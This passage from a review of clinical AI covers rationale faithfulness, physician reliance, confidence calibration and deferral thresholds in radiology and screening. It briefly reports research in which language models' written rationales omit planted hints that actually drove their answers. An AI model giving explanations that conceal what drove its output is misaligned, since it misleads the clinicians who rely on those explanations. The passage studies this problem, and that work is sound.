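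Test results may depend as much on the choice of questions as on the choice of model. When a model can answer an exam question correctly without writing anything down, its written reasoning probably has little effect on the answer. When it can solve a harder problem only by working through the steps in writing, the answer depends partly on those steps. Exam questions could therefore understate how much the reasoning matters in a difficult case. They could also overstate how well a model handles a real chart, which is longer and messier, with many more potential hints.

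Many recent commercial models reason in text that the user never sees, then write a separate explanation. Even if the hidden text is faithful, it doesn't help a doctor who sees only the explanation. A hospital that wants to rely on rationales would do best to repeat the hint and removal tests on the version it runs, using its own kind of notes, and to rerun some unedited cases as a control.

### Whether readers can judge a rationale

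Afolabi and colleagues also asked five physicians and ten lay people to rate the three models' answers to 30 posts from an online medical forum. On a scale from 1 to 5, the physicians gave ChatGPT-5 an average of 4.03 for medical accuracy, compared with 3.65 for Claude and 3.49 for Gemini. They considered ChatGPT-5's answers the least likely to cause harm. The lay raters liked all three models about equally. Lay people tended to find ChatGPT-5's answers harder to understand when physicians rated those answers as more accurate and complete.

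The physicians' ratings can't assess faithfulness, although the paper presents them that way. The raters judged new answers to patients, not the rationales from the exam questions, and nobody can tell from reading an answer what produced it. The ratings do suggest that lay readers would struggle to notice when one model's advice is less accurate than another's, but this is tentative because there were so few raters and they agreed only moderately.

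### Checking the content instead

A rationale can be useful even if it is unfaithful, because a doctor can still check whether the patient's blood pressure is low and whether the guideline recommends the drug. Similarly, a reader can check a mathematical proof without knowing how the mathematician thought of it. Xu and colleagues accept this possibility, and their tests do not rule it out. In the invented intensive-care case, the rationale cited low blood pressure, but the doctor found at the bedside that the pressure was stable. Checking the rationale gave her a sound reason to override the alert, even though the repeat lactate orders had caused the alert.

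This kind of checking tests whether the facts support the conclusion, which is often what a doctor needs to know. It does not reveal what is wrong with the model, and it works less well when the rationale is accurate but omits the evidence against the model's answer. It also depends on the doctor checking properly.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested how well physicians judge whether the passages a language model cites support its answer. Chanda also led the melanoma studies, but this system, CORA, works with text. It searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, then gives an answer with the passages it used. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. After seeing CORA's answer and cited passages for each question, they judged whether each passage supported the answer and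 could change their own answer.

Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of the physicians who rated a question thought that at least one cited passage supported its answer, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. These results are good evidence that checkable sources help.

But the same check often failed when CORA was wrong and a citation looked convincing. In 48 cases, a physician started with the right answer and CORA disagreed. Physicians kept their right answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they saw no support for CORA in the citations, but in only eight of the 23 where they thought a citation supported it. A passage can be about the right disease or drug without establishing the answer, and physicians seem to have had trouble telling the difference.

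These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random. A physician who already found CORA's answer persuasive may have been more inclined to see support for it, even though she was instructed to judge the two separately. The study also had no group that saw the answers without citations, so it is unclear how much of the overall gain came from the sources. Some of the gain may have come from having a second chance at each question.

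### Trials of written reasoning with physicians

Most trials of language models in medicine compare doctors who have access to one with doctors who do not. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), a trial with 50 physicians, found no significant benefit from access. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a newer trial in which physicians who used AI did better than those with conventional resources, but not clearly better than the AI alone. Neither trial isolated the effect of the written reasoning.

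In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases from a short description and one or two scans. They randomly assigned each radiologist to work alone or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2).

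Part of the 7.2-point advantage may have come from GPT-4's better diagnoses. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it wrote out its reasoning and in 15 when it did not, and one extra correct case can add up to five points to a radiologist's score. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning remained after statistical adjustment for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right. It was no longer statistically significant (94.0% accuracy against 89.6%) in an analysis limited to cases in which GPT-4 was consistently right or wrong across all three formats. That analysis left out some of the data, so it could have missed a real benefit.

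The researchers conclude that the step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists identify errors. That is plausible compared with the ranked list, where radiologists followed a wrong first suggestion 63% to 80% of the time, but not compared with a diagnosis alone. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses in 30.4% of cases with the reasoning and in 25.0% or 30.6% without it, depending on whether the short text accompanying the diagnosis was correct. If the reasoning did help, it probably did so by persuading them to accept correct diagnoses. They accepted a correct diagnosis about as often when the reasoning contained mistakes (94.0%) as when it did not (90.8%), so they may not have been checking the steps very closely.

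*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* also found that seeing a model's reasoning did not reduce the effect of biased answers on physicians. The physicians saw the model's answer first and its chain of thought afterwards. When the answer was biased, their own diagnoses often failed to improve or got worse. The estimates are extremely imprecise, with one confidence interval running from about 6 to nearly 5,900, so they give almost no information about the size of the effect.

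NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises another trial, in which researchers deliberately added errors to the AI's suggestions. The 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course in using AI, and they worked through six invented cases with the option of consulting GPT-4o. Those whose suggestions contained serious clinical errors scored significantly lower for diagnostic reasoning than those whose suggestions were error-free. About 70% of participants chose to consult the model, and neither the training nor the freedom to ignore it was enough to prevent the harm to their reasoning. The trial does not show whether the wrong recommendations or the fluent text around them lowered the scores. To separate the two, researchers would have to give physicians the same wrong diagnosis with and without a rationale.

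In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), researchers planted different kinds of flaws in chains of reasoning and asked people whether they noticed them and how much they trusted the model. Participants who spotted a flaw reported much lower trust, but those who missed it trusted the model almost as much as if the reasoning had been sound. Omitted steps were the hardest flaws to notice, perhaps because readers filled them in themselves.

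The rationales in the hint experiment also failed by omission, but an unmentioned hint is even harder to detect than a missing step. A careful reader who could find a missing step may still overlook the hint, because the medical argument can seem complete without it.

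## Confidence scores shown to clinicians

If a doctor cannot see that a planted hint produced a language model's answer, a low confidence score could protect her by prompting her to check the answer, though it would not explain it. This works only if scores are lower when answers are more likely to be wrong and if doctors respond to them sensibly.

### Where the scores come from

A classifier is a model that sorts cases into categories, usually by giving each category a probability. For a breast ultrasound image, it might give 85% for a malignant tumour, 10% for a benign one and 5% for healthy tissue, and the screen would show the largest figure as the confidence score. For a yes-or-no finding, confidence is the probability of the more likely answer.

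Confidence scores can be badly wrong. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering general questions with AI help, cites earlier evidence that modern neural networks often make mistakes even when they assign high probabilities to their answers.

Developers can also run a model several times and count how often its answers agree. If six of the seven answers in the San Diego sepsis pilot matched, the score would be 86%, although the shared answer could still be wrong.

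A language model can write a percentage when someone asks how sure it is. It generates that number as text, just as it generates a rationale, so the number may not match the model's consistency or accuracy. For example, a model might write "95%" beside an answer that it gives in only six out of ten runs.

### Measuring calibration

A common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort N outputs into K bins by confidence, often ten, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of outputs that were right. If bin k holds nₖ outputs, with average confidence cₖ and accuracy aₖ, then:

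ECE = (n₁/N) × |a₁ − c₁| + (n₂/N) × |a₂ − c₂| + … + (n_K/N) × |a_K − c_K|

For example, a model marks 600 outputs as 90% confident, and 480 of them (80%) are right. It marks another 400 as 60% confident, and 300 of them (75%) are right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.12, so confidence is off by 12 percentage points on average. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026), a study of radiologists' own confidence, mainly uses a cruder measure, the gap between average confidence and overall accuracy. In this example, both are 78%, so the gap is zero, because the model's overconfidence in the first group cancels its underconfidence in the second.

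The ECE also misses errors that cancel out within a bin. Suppose that a system marks 1,000 outputs as 90% confident and 900 are right. Its ECE is zero. But 100 of those outputs concern one subgroup of patients, and only 50 of them are right. Of the other 900 outputs, 850 are right, or 94%. The score is slightly too low for most patients and 40 points too high for the subgroup, whose doctors see "90%" beside outputs that are right half the time. Chance is unlikely to explain this gap, since the 95% confidence interval for 50 out of 100 runs from about 40% to 60%. The New York no-show model had a similar hidden gap for evening appointments. Finding such a gap requires checking the affected group separately.

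In the same example, all 1,000 outputs carry the same score, so a clinician can't use it to pick out the 100 wrong ones. To help with individual decisions, a score has to be calibrated and also lower for wrong outputs than for right ones.

### An override study without clinicians

Reliable confidence scores might lead clinicians to override good advice less often. *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics* (Yu, Gomez-Cabello and colleagues, 2025) appears to report a large effect of this kind. With its framework for confidence calibration, the override rate fell from 87.64% to 33.29%, and it was 1.7% for outputs with a confidence of 90% to 99%.

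However, no practising clinician saw or overrode any of these outputs. Yu and colleagues used old records of 6,689 cardiovascular cases from MIMIC-III, a database of patients admitted to a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. A language model, Qwen 2.5, generated a diagnosis for each case and rated its own confidence and the transparency of its reasoning. The researchers then calculated a total:

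total = (w₁ × confidence) + (w₂ × similarity) + (w₃ × length)

Confidence is the model's stated percentage, rescaled to between 0.5 and 1. Similarity measures how close the model's diagnosis is in meaning to the one doctors recorded. Length is 1 for a diagnosis of 30 to 100 characters and 0.7 for any other. If the total fell below a threshold, the researchers counted the diagnosis as overridden. The weights and the threshold depended on the model's rating of its own transparency.

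Overrides fell from 87.64% to 33.29% because the researchers adjusted their system, including its thresholds, not because anyone behaved differently. They could have reduced overrides to zero by setting the threshold to zero.

The results by confidence are also partly circular, because confidence is one of the ingredients of the total:

| Confidence stated by the model | Diagnoses | Overridden by the formula |
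|---|---|---|
| 70–79% | 148 | 99.3% |
| 80–89% | 4,243 | 48.1% |
| 90–99% | 2,298 | 1.7% |

The paper gives the count behind the last figure as 390, which would be 17%, but its other totals imply about 40.

When the model reports high transparency and the highest possible confidence for a diagnosis, the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the threshold is 0.55. A diagnosis that barely resembles the recorded one, with a similarity of 0.1, then scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.73. This is well above the threshold, so the formula accepts it. The paper describes the low override rate as "near-complete clinical acceptance", but the formula can accept a confident diagnosis that a clinician would reject.

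The similarity term is also impractical because it requires the doctors' own diagnosis, and once they have made one, the AI's advice comes too late. The model's task may also have been unusually easy, because its source notes included discharge summaries, which often state the final diagnosis. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to compare their results with physicians' real-time decisions.

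Despite its name, the study does not show whether the model's confidence scores were calibrated. It reports how often the formula overrode diagnoses at each confidence level, but not how often those diagnoses were right. The model reported at least 80% confidence in 98% of cases. Those scores would be reasonable if nearly all its diagnoses were right, but far too high if half were wrong. To test calibration, researchers could remove the final diagnosis from the notes, ask doctors to mark each of the model's answers right or wrong, and calculate the expected calibration error (ECE) for all patients and for important subgroups.

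Even if real clinicians had overridden fewer outputs, their decisions would not necessarily have been safer, because some of the outputs they followed could have been wrong. In a hypothetical set of 100 outputs, 80 are right. At first, clinicians override 40, including all 20 wrong ones. After the hospital adds confidence scores, they override only ten, five of them wrong. They now follow 75 right outputs instead of 60, but also 15 wrong ones instead of none. If those 15 errors lead to missed cancers, the scores have done more harm than good.

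### Effects on trust

Information about an AI system's performance does affect clinicians' trust, but their trust and behaviour can change in opposite directions. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024), Gomez, Smith and colleagues asked 121 US telehealth providers to judge whether patients had strep throat, a bacterial infection. Each provider assessed four cases with the Modified Centor Score, a familiar checklist of symptoms and age, and then four with AI advice based on a photograph of the throat.

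The researchers randomly assigned providers to see one of three additions to the AI's advice. One group saw performance figures, such as sensitivity (the share of infected patients the AI detects). Another saw a chart of how much features such as redness and pus contributed to the prediction, and the third saw example cases.

| Support | Mean trust (out of 7) | Agreement with the advice | Infections identified | Uninfected patients referred for a test |
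|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centor score | 4.95 | 42% | 10% | 30% |
| AI with performance figures | 4.65 | 69% | 62% | 45% |
| AI with feature contributions | 4.62 | 63% | 60% | 51% |
| AI with examples | 4.82 | 76% | 62% | 40% |

When providers saw performance figures or feature contributions, they trusted the AI significantly less than the Centor score but agreed with the AI more. They also asked for more tests on uninfected patients, which fits their lower trust. Gomez and colleagues think the Centor score benefited from being familiar and endorsed by medical organisations. *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences* reports that a briefing on the high sensitivity of a chest X-ray tool reassured one doctor about its normal results.

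The large gain in infections identified partly reflects how the researchers presented the Centor score. The score gave infected patients only an 11% to 17% chance of strep throat, and the researchers counted a "no" as disagreement with it, even though "no" is a sensible answer for a patient with an 83% chance of being uninfected. The AI gave only a positive or negative result, which was easier to follow. The Centor cases also always came first.

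The performance figures were the same for every patient, so providers could not tell from them when the AI was unsure about a particular throat. The AI was also never wrong, so the experiment cannot show how providers would perform with incorrect advice, as Ba Srada, Bawazir and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*. The providers' extra caution was unnecessary here, but it could be valuable with a real system.

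Scores for individual cases have a more direct effect. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 28 US clinicians, most of them radiologists, to diagnose breast ultrasound images with an AI system that was 81% accurate. High confidence scores substantially raised their trust. Low scores reduced their trust and their agreement with the system, and they took longer to diagnose. That extra caution would be desirable if the low scores fell on the doubtful cases.

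A good display of confidence should make people trust some outputs less, so a general rise in trust is less reassuring. In one experiment covered by *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, the system marked the parts of pathology images that led to high- or low-confidence predictions, and 70% of the pathologists agreed that this increased their trust.

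The accuracy clinicians have seen from an AI may also influence them more than the confidence score it displays. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment by Rechkemmer and Yin in which an AI's stated confidence affected whether people believed it was right, but the accuracy they had observed had a stronger effect on whether they accepted its answers. If clinicians respond the same way, a long run of correct outputs could lead them to disregard a low score on the next one.

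### Effects on appropriate reliance

To measure appropriate reliance, researchers need to know whether the clinician's initial answer or the AI's was right. They can then count how often clinicians switch to the AI's answer when it is right and they are wrong, and how often they keep their own answer when they are right and the AI is wrong. An override rate does not separate these two situations.

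*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, an online experiment with dermatologists, reports that they adopted correct AI advice in only 10% of the cases where they had been wrong, but kept their own correct answer in 86% of the cases where the AI was wrong. They avoided bad advice mainly because they rejected nearly all advice. A confidence score would have improved their reliance on the AI only if it had led them to accept more of the correct advice without accepting much more of the wrong advice.

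The evidence that scores do this is weak. In Rezaeian and colleagues' experiment, high scores led to over-reliance and less accurate diagnoses. But the experiment had only 28 participants, and they saw the displays in a fixed order, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results. The finding is still plausible, because if a high score makes clinicians check less, they will catch fewer of the system's confident mistakes.

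*Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) tested how five medical experts classified blood cells with the help of a model's predictions and uncertainty scores. The test deliberately included wrong predictions, some with high uncertainty and others with low. The experts agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. The scores did not prevent over-reliance, but they may have reduced it. The study had no comparison group without scores, so it could not measure this.

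Experiments outside medicine also give reason for caution. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer, while explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. However, *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* cites a study in which explanations made people accept more recommendations but did not improve performance beyond what confidence scores alone had achieved. It also reports that when an AI hedged its answers in words, people accepted fewer of them but were no more accurate, apparently because the hedging made them more sceptical of right and wrong answers alike.

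Few clinical studies of trust could detect this problem. Strong and colleagues found that only six of the 57 studies that measured trust assessed whether it matched the system's reliability.

### Effects on diagnostic accuracy

The best evidence on accuracy comes from an experiment that Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) describe in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. In it, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 patients, with and without an AI system's probability for each finding. The researchers measured accuracy by comparing the radiologists' judgements with the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

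The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and seeing its probabilities moved the radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to the AI's, but their accuracy did not improve on average. The probabilities helped when they were close to zero, indicating that a finding was very likely absent. When the probabilities were in the middle of the range, indicating uncertainty, radiologists did worse than without them. Radiologists also did worse with AI when they were already confident without it that a finding was absent.

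The experiment compared readings with and without AI within each range of probabilities, so the difficulty of the cases can't explain the harm. A simple comparison of high-confidence and low-confidence cases couldn't rule that out, because uncertain cases are usually harder and people would make more mistakes on them anyway.

Lack of preparation is not an obvious explanation either. The radiologists had seen 50 example cases with the AI's output and had to pass a comprehension test. Agarwal and colleagues instead blame the way they combined the AI's evidence with their own. They describe this with an equation for the log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that a finding is present divided by the chance that it is absent:

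log-odds with AI = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log-odds without AI)

A perfect reasoner would have b = d = 1 and would count only the AI's evidence that she did not already have. The radiologists gave roughly the right weight to their own judgement (d was close to 1) but too little to the AI (b was below 1). They also treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray.

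This double counting can mislead a radiologist even if she gives the AI too little weight. Suppose she sees a shadow and thinks there is a 70% chance of disease. The AI has responded to the same shadow and adds nothing new, so she should stay at 70%. If she treats its output as independent evidence that doubles the odds, she goes from 7:3 to 14:3, or 82%. If she gives that evidence only half its weight, she still reaches 77%. A calibrated score does not solve this, because she also needs to know how much of the AI's evidence she has already used. An explanation that identified the shadow might help her work that out, but the experiment did not test one.

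Martin reanalysed the same experiment using 15 findings, whereas Agarwal and colleagues had concentrated on two. Average accuracy was 90.09% without AI and 90.61% with it. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose own confidence was better calibrated gained more from AI. This suggests that clinicians need to know when they are likely to be wrong, as well as when the AI is. But this association was statistically significant when Martin measured calibration as the simple gap between average confidence and accuracy (p = 0.026), and not with the ten-bin ECE (p = 0.24).

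Training clinicians to judge when to trust AI may be difficult. In *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, ten physicians who did such an exercise diagnosed 41.5% of cases correctly, compared with 46% for ten who did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only 61.5% of the exercise group's judgments about whether to trust the AI were correct.

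Some evidence favours scores. Gomez and colleagues cite a skin cancer study in which clinicians were more accurate when they saw the AI's probabilities for several possible diagnoses than when they had no support. As with the explanations in earlier trials, this comparison does not separate the effect of the AI's diagnosis from the effect of how the screen presented it. A trial could isolate the effect of scores by giving every clinician the same diagnoses, some of them wrong, and randomly varying whether a confidence score appeared beside them.

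Wrong scores can lead clinicians to choose worse treatments. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) reports a later study by the team that ran the Michigan heat map trial. The team asked 259 clinicians to treat patients with acute respiratory failure in written cases. The AI scored each possible cause from 0 ("unlikely") to 100 ("likely"). For conditions the AI got wrong, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw its scores.

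Other clinicians in the experiment saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong scores and a few of the right ones. Their accuracy was 55%, so hiding the scores recovered less than half of the loss. They gave unnecessary treatment about as often as clinicians without AI, but they failed to treat 42% of the conditions that needed treatment, compared with 31% without AI. They had all confirmed beforehand that the message did not mean the patient was free of the disease. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some may have taken it that way anyway, or that the scores still on the screen drew their attention to other causes. The researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to choose which scores to hide, but a hospital would have to choose before anyone knew the diagnosis.

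## Confidence thresholds that decide which cases a person reads

A hospital can show confidence scores to clinicians, and it can also use them to decide whether a person reads a case at all. The software then handles some cases alone and passes the others to a person, which is called deferral.

### How deferral works

Many chest X-ray products score several abnormalities separately, so someone has to combine the scores before the software can clear normal films. In *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists' workload*, researchers took the highest of ten abnormality scores, each from 0 to 100, and subtracted it from 100 to get a "normality" score. If a film's highest score is 12, for fluid around the lung, its normality is 88. With a cut-off of 85, the software would release this film as normal but send a film with a normality of 80 to a radiologist.

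Moving the cut-off trades workload against missed disease. AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out ‘unremarkable’ chest x-rays?* gives one AI tool's results at three cut-offs. Applied to 10,000 films, of which 2,000 show something remarkable, they would produce these numbers:

| Cut-off | Unremarkable films released | Remarkable films missed |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1,960 | 2 |
| Middle | 3,768 | 20 |
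| Loose | 4,216 | 40 |

Going from the strict cut-off to the middle one spares radiologists about 100 unremarkable films for each extra miss, but going from the middle to the loose one spares them only about 22. The choice of cut-off depends on how much harm a miss does and what else the radiologists could do with the time, so the hospital could not determine it from an explanation of the model's outputs.

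### The same cut-off at another hospital

A cut-off that is safe at one hospital may be riskier at another, even if the software performs equally well at both. Suppose that it has 99% sensitivity, so it passes 99% of abnormal films to a radiologist, and 30% specificity, so it releases 30% of normal films. Each hospital takes 10,000 X-rays:

| | Hospital with 2,000 abnormal films | Hospital with 4,000 abnormal films |
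|---|---|---|
| Abnormal films released | 1% of 2,000 = 20 | 1% of 4,000 = 40 |
| Normal films released | 30% of 8,000 = 2,400 | 30% of 6,000 = 1,800 |
| All films released | 2,420 | 1,840 |
| Share of released films that are abnormal | 0.8% | 2.2% |

At the second hospital, a "normal" result is more than two and a half times as likely to be wrong, and the software saves less work. In practice, sensitivity and specificity also vary between hospitals, because patients and equipment differ.

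Software can miss a large share of abnormal films even when very few of the films it releases are abnormal. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) includes an Indian study of about a million films in which the system missed a third of the abnormal ones. Only 0.1% of the films it released were abnormal, because only 0.3% of all the films were. A hospital therefore needs to know the sensitivity as well as the error rate among released films.

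### The MASAI trial

The strongest evidence for using a score to allocate radiologists' time comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to screening with AI support.

In the study reported by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, a system called Transpara gave each mammogram in the AI group a cancer risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The threshold was therefore based on cancer risk rather than the system's confidence, and a person still read every scan. Radiologists could see the score. For scores of 8 to 10, they first read the scan unaided and then saw marks on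 any areas the system had flagged as suspicious.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the final results, including interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

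| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings, and the false-positive rate barely changed. The researchers mainly wanted to know whether interval cancers would increase, and had decided beforehand to accept at most 20% more of them in the AI group. The ratio between the groups was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the trial met this standard but did not show that AI reduced interval cancers.

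The rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared between rounds. Chance may account for part of this difference. A later screening might have found some of the extra cancers anyway, and others might never have harmed the woman. Finding cancers that would never cause harm is called overdiagnosis, and it also raises the measured sensitivity. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that none of the trial's three analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

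The trial tested more than a threshold, because radiologists also saw the system's marks and risk scores. The marks may have helped them find cancers, and Lång and colleagues intended the scores to influence them. They expected radiologists to recall fewer healthy women when they knew the risk was low, and to miss fewer cancers when they knew it was high. In effect, they tried to use automation bias to improve radiologists' decisions. They also warned that radiologists might rely on the system too much once studies had shown it to be safe.

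MASAI is good evidence for the whole procedure, in which a radiologist read every scan. The marks showed radiologists where to check, as the heat maps for lung lesions did in Senoner and colleagues' experiment, but nobody had to know why a scan received its score.

### Removing the last reader

It is tempting to go further and let the software clear the lowest-risk mammograms alone. Lång and colleagues' earlier analysis, of the first 39,996 women in the AI group, gives an idea of what this would involve:

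| Risk score | Women | Readers | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | 6 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | 30 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | 208 |

Another 306 women had no score because the software could not process their scans. Leaving the scans with scores of 1 to 7 unread would have removed about two-thirds of the remaining readings, but it would also have missed at least six cancers that radiologists found.

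The radiologists also had information that the software lacked. Of the 440 women they recalled with scores of 1 to 9, 114 had reported symptoms such as a lump. A programme that removed the reader would need another way to act on these reports. The analysis does not show how many of the six cancers were in women with symptoms.

The table also shows that the distribution of scores can shift between populations. The system's makers had set it so that about a tenth of examinations would receive each score, but only 7% of these women received a 10. A programme that had planned its staffing to double-read a tenth of scans would have double-read fewer.

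*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that some clinics in the United States and Hungary also already use AI, as does the screening programme in Denmark's Capital Region, where AI-assisted reading cut the workload by 33.5% and the recall rate by 20.5%. The same paper cautions that the benefits depend on the tool and how a programme uses it, so MASAI's results do not necessarily apply to another product or to a procedure in which nobody reads the low-risk scans.

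### Autonomous reports from ChestLink

ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, handles some chest X-rays without a human reader. It signs off those with no abnormal findings and sends all others to radiologists, according to Sectra's current product description, *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI*. Sectra, a Swedish imaging company, completed its purchase of Oxipit in April (Sectra, 2026). ChestLink has a Class IIb certificate under European medical device rules, which allows its sale in the European Economic Area.

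*Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues) tested ChestLink on past X-rays from 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals. ChestLink caught 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal films and released 120 of the 429 normal ones. These rates are close to those in the worked example above, but 72% of the Danish films were abnormal, so 10 of the 130 released films (7.7%) were abnormal. At a hospital where 20% of films were abnormal, the same rates would mean that about 0.8% of released films were abnormal.

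That still compares well with the radiologists' original reports, which identified only 72.3% of the abnormal films, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports*. But a count of misses does not measure their severity. In the later evaluation with three cut-offs, also by Plesner, the AI's mistakes were potentially more severe on average than the radiologists'. Plesner told AuntMinnie this was probably because radiologists consider the patient's clinical situation and the AI does not.

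The savings in the Danish test were modest because ChestLink released only 8.5% of the films. The software should do better where most patients are healthy. Oxipit describes a Finnish study of 9,579 primary care X-rays with 99.8% sensitivity and 36.4% specificity. If about half the films were normal, as the study's final readings suggest, ChestLink released roughly 1,700 films, of which about ten (0.6%) were abnormal. That share is less than a tenth of the Danish figure. AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxipit secures Lithuanian ChestLink contract* reports that a clinic in Kaunas uses ChestLink for preventive check-ups of employees and drivers, the kind of setting where a cut-off for normal films makes most sense.

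Oxipit's *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?* recommends that a hospital first run ChestLink on its past films, then let staff supervise its reports, and only then allow it to report alone. This order is sensible because the hospital can measure the local error rate during the first two stages, while radiologists still read every film.

Vasilev and colleagues conclude that such systems are ready for clinical practice. Their review covers 11 studies, only two of them prospective. The only large study under real-world conditions was a Russian one that Vasilev also led. It reported no false alarms among 315,201 normal films, whereas a system in a Korean health-screening study flagged more than half of the normal films. The evidence supports careful local trials more than general adoption. Some hospitals still use AI only to put urgent films first. Queen Victoria Hospital (2026)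 in England, for example, introduced a tool in August that helps prioritise X-rays for a clinician to report.

### Deferring only when people do better

Passing doubtful cases to a person helps only if the person is more likely than the AI to be right about them. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) built this condition into CoDoC (Complementarity-driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), a method they describe in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*. CoDoC uses past cases for which the AI's score, the clinicians' opinion and the true diagnosis are known. For each level of the score, it estimates whether the AI or the clinicians did better, and it defers to the clinicians at the levels where they did better.

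Suppose that at scores around 0.4, the AI was right in 80 of 100 past cases and clinicians were right in 88. CoDoC would defer new cases with that score to a clinician. If at scores around 0.6 the AI was right in 75 of 100 and clinicians in 70, CoDoC would let the AI decide, even though the AI is less accurate at 0.6 than at 0.4. The actual calculation also weighs missed disease against false alarms, according to the hospital's priorities. Because few past cases share any exact score, CoDoC smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores. It doesn't need access to the model's internal workings, so a hospital could use it with a black-box model.

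In a test on records from 25,856 British women, one version of CoDoC referred some cases for the usual double reading. It matched double reading of every case in cancer detection, reduced recalls from 48 to 41 per 1,000 women and cut the average number of readings per case from 2.1 to 0.7.

On chest X-rays from Bangladesh, CoDoC reduced false alarms for three of five commercial tuberculosis AI systems but did not improve the other two, which were the most accurate. The researchers then gave CoDoC an unfair advantage by fitting it directly to the test cases, with up to ten separate ranges of scores in which to defer, but this made almost no difference for those two systems. Sending their uncertain films to a radiologist would not have made the results more accurate.

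CoDoC can also adapt to a new hospital. A breast cancer model did worse on women from an American screening centre than on the population its developers trained it for. After researchers refitted CoDoC's deferral rule to local cases, the combination did better than either the model or a single radiologist. Refitting requires local cases with known diagnoses, and a small hospital may not have many.

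All these results come from simulations with old records. The radiologists read their films without knowing that an AI system would later pass them some of the cases. Knowing this might have changed their decisions, as a deferral message may have done in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment. A reader who receives only deferred cases might also become more cautious or more tired. Google DeepMind (2023) described the setting as hypothetical. The code is public, but the researchers said prospective studies would have to confirm the benefit.

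### Doctors who work with a threshold

*Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences* reports interviews with 20 doctors at a public clinic in Singapore, where software called Lunit sorts chest X-rays. If Lunit classifies a film as normal, the doctor can look at it and send the patient home, and a radiologist reports on it by the next day. If Lunit classifies it as abnormal, a radiologist reports on it the same day. A radiologist therefore reads every film, and the threshold affects how soon that happens.

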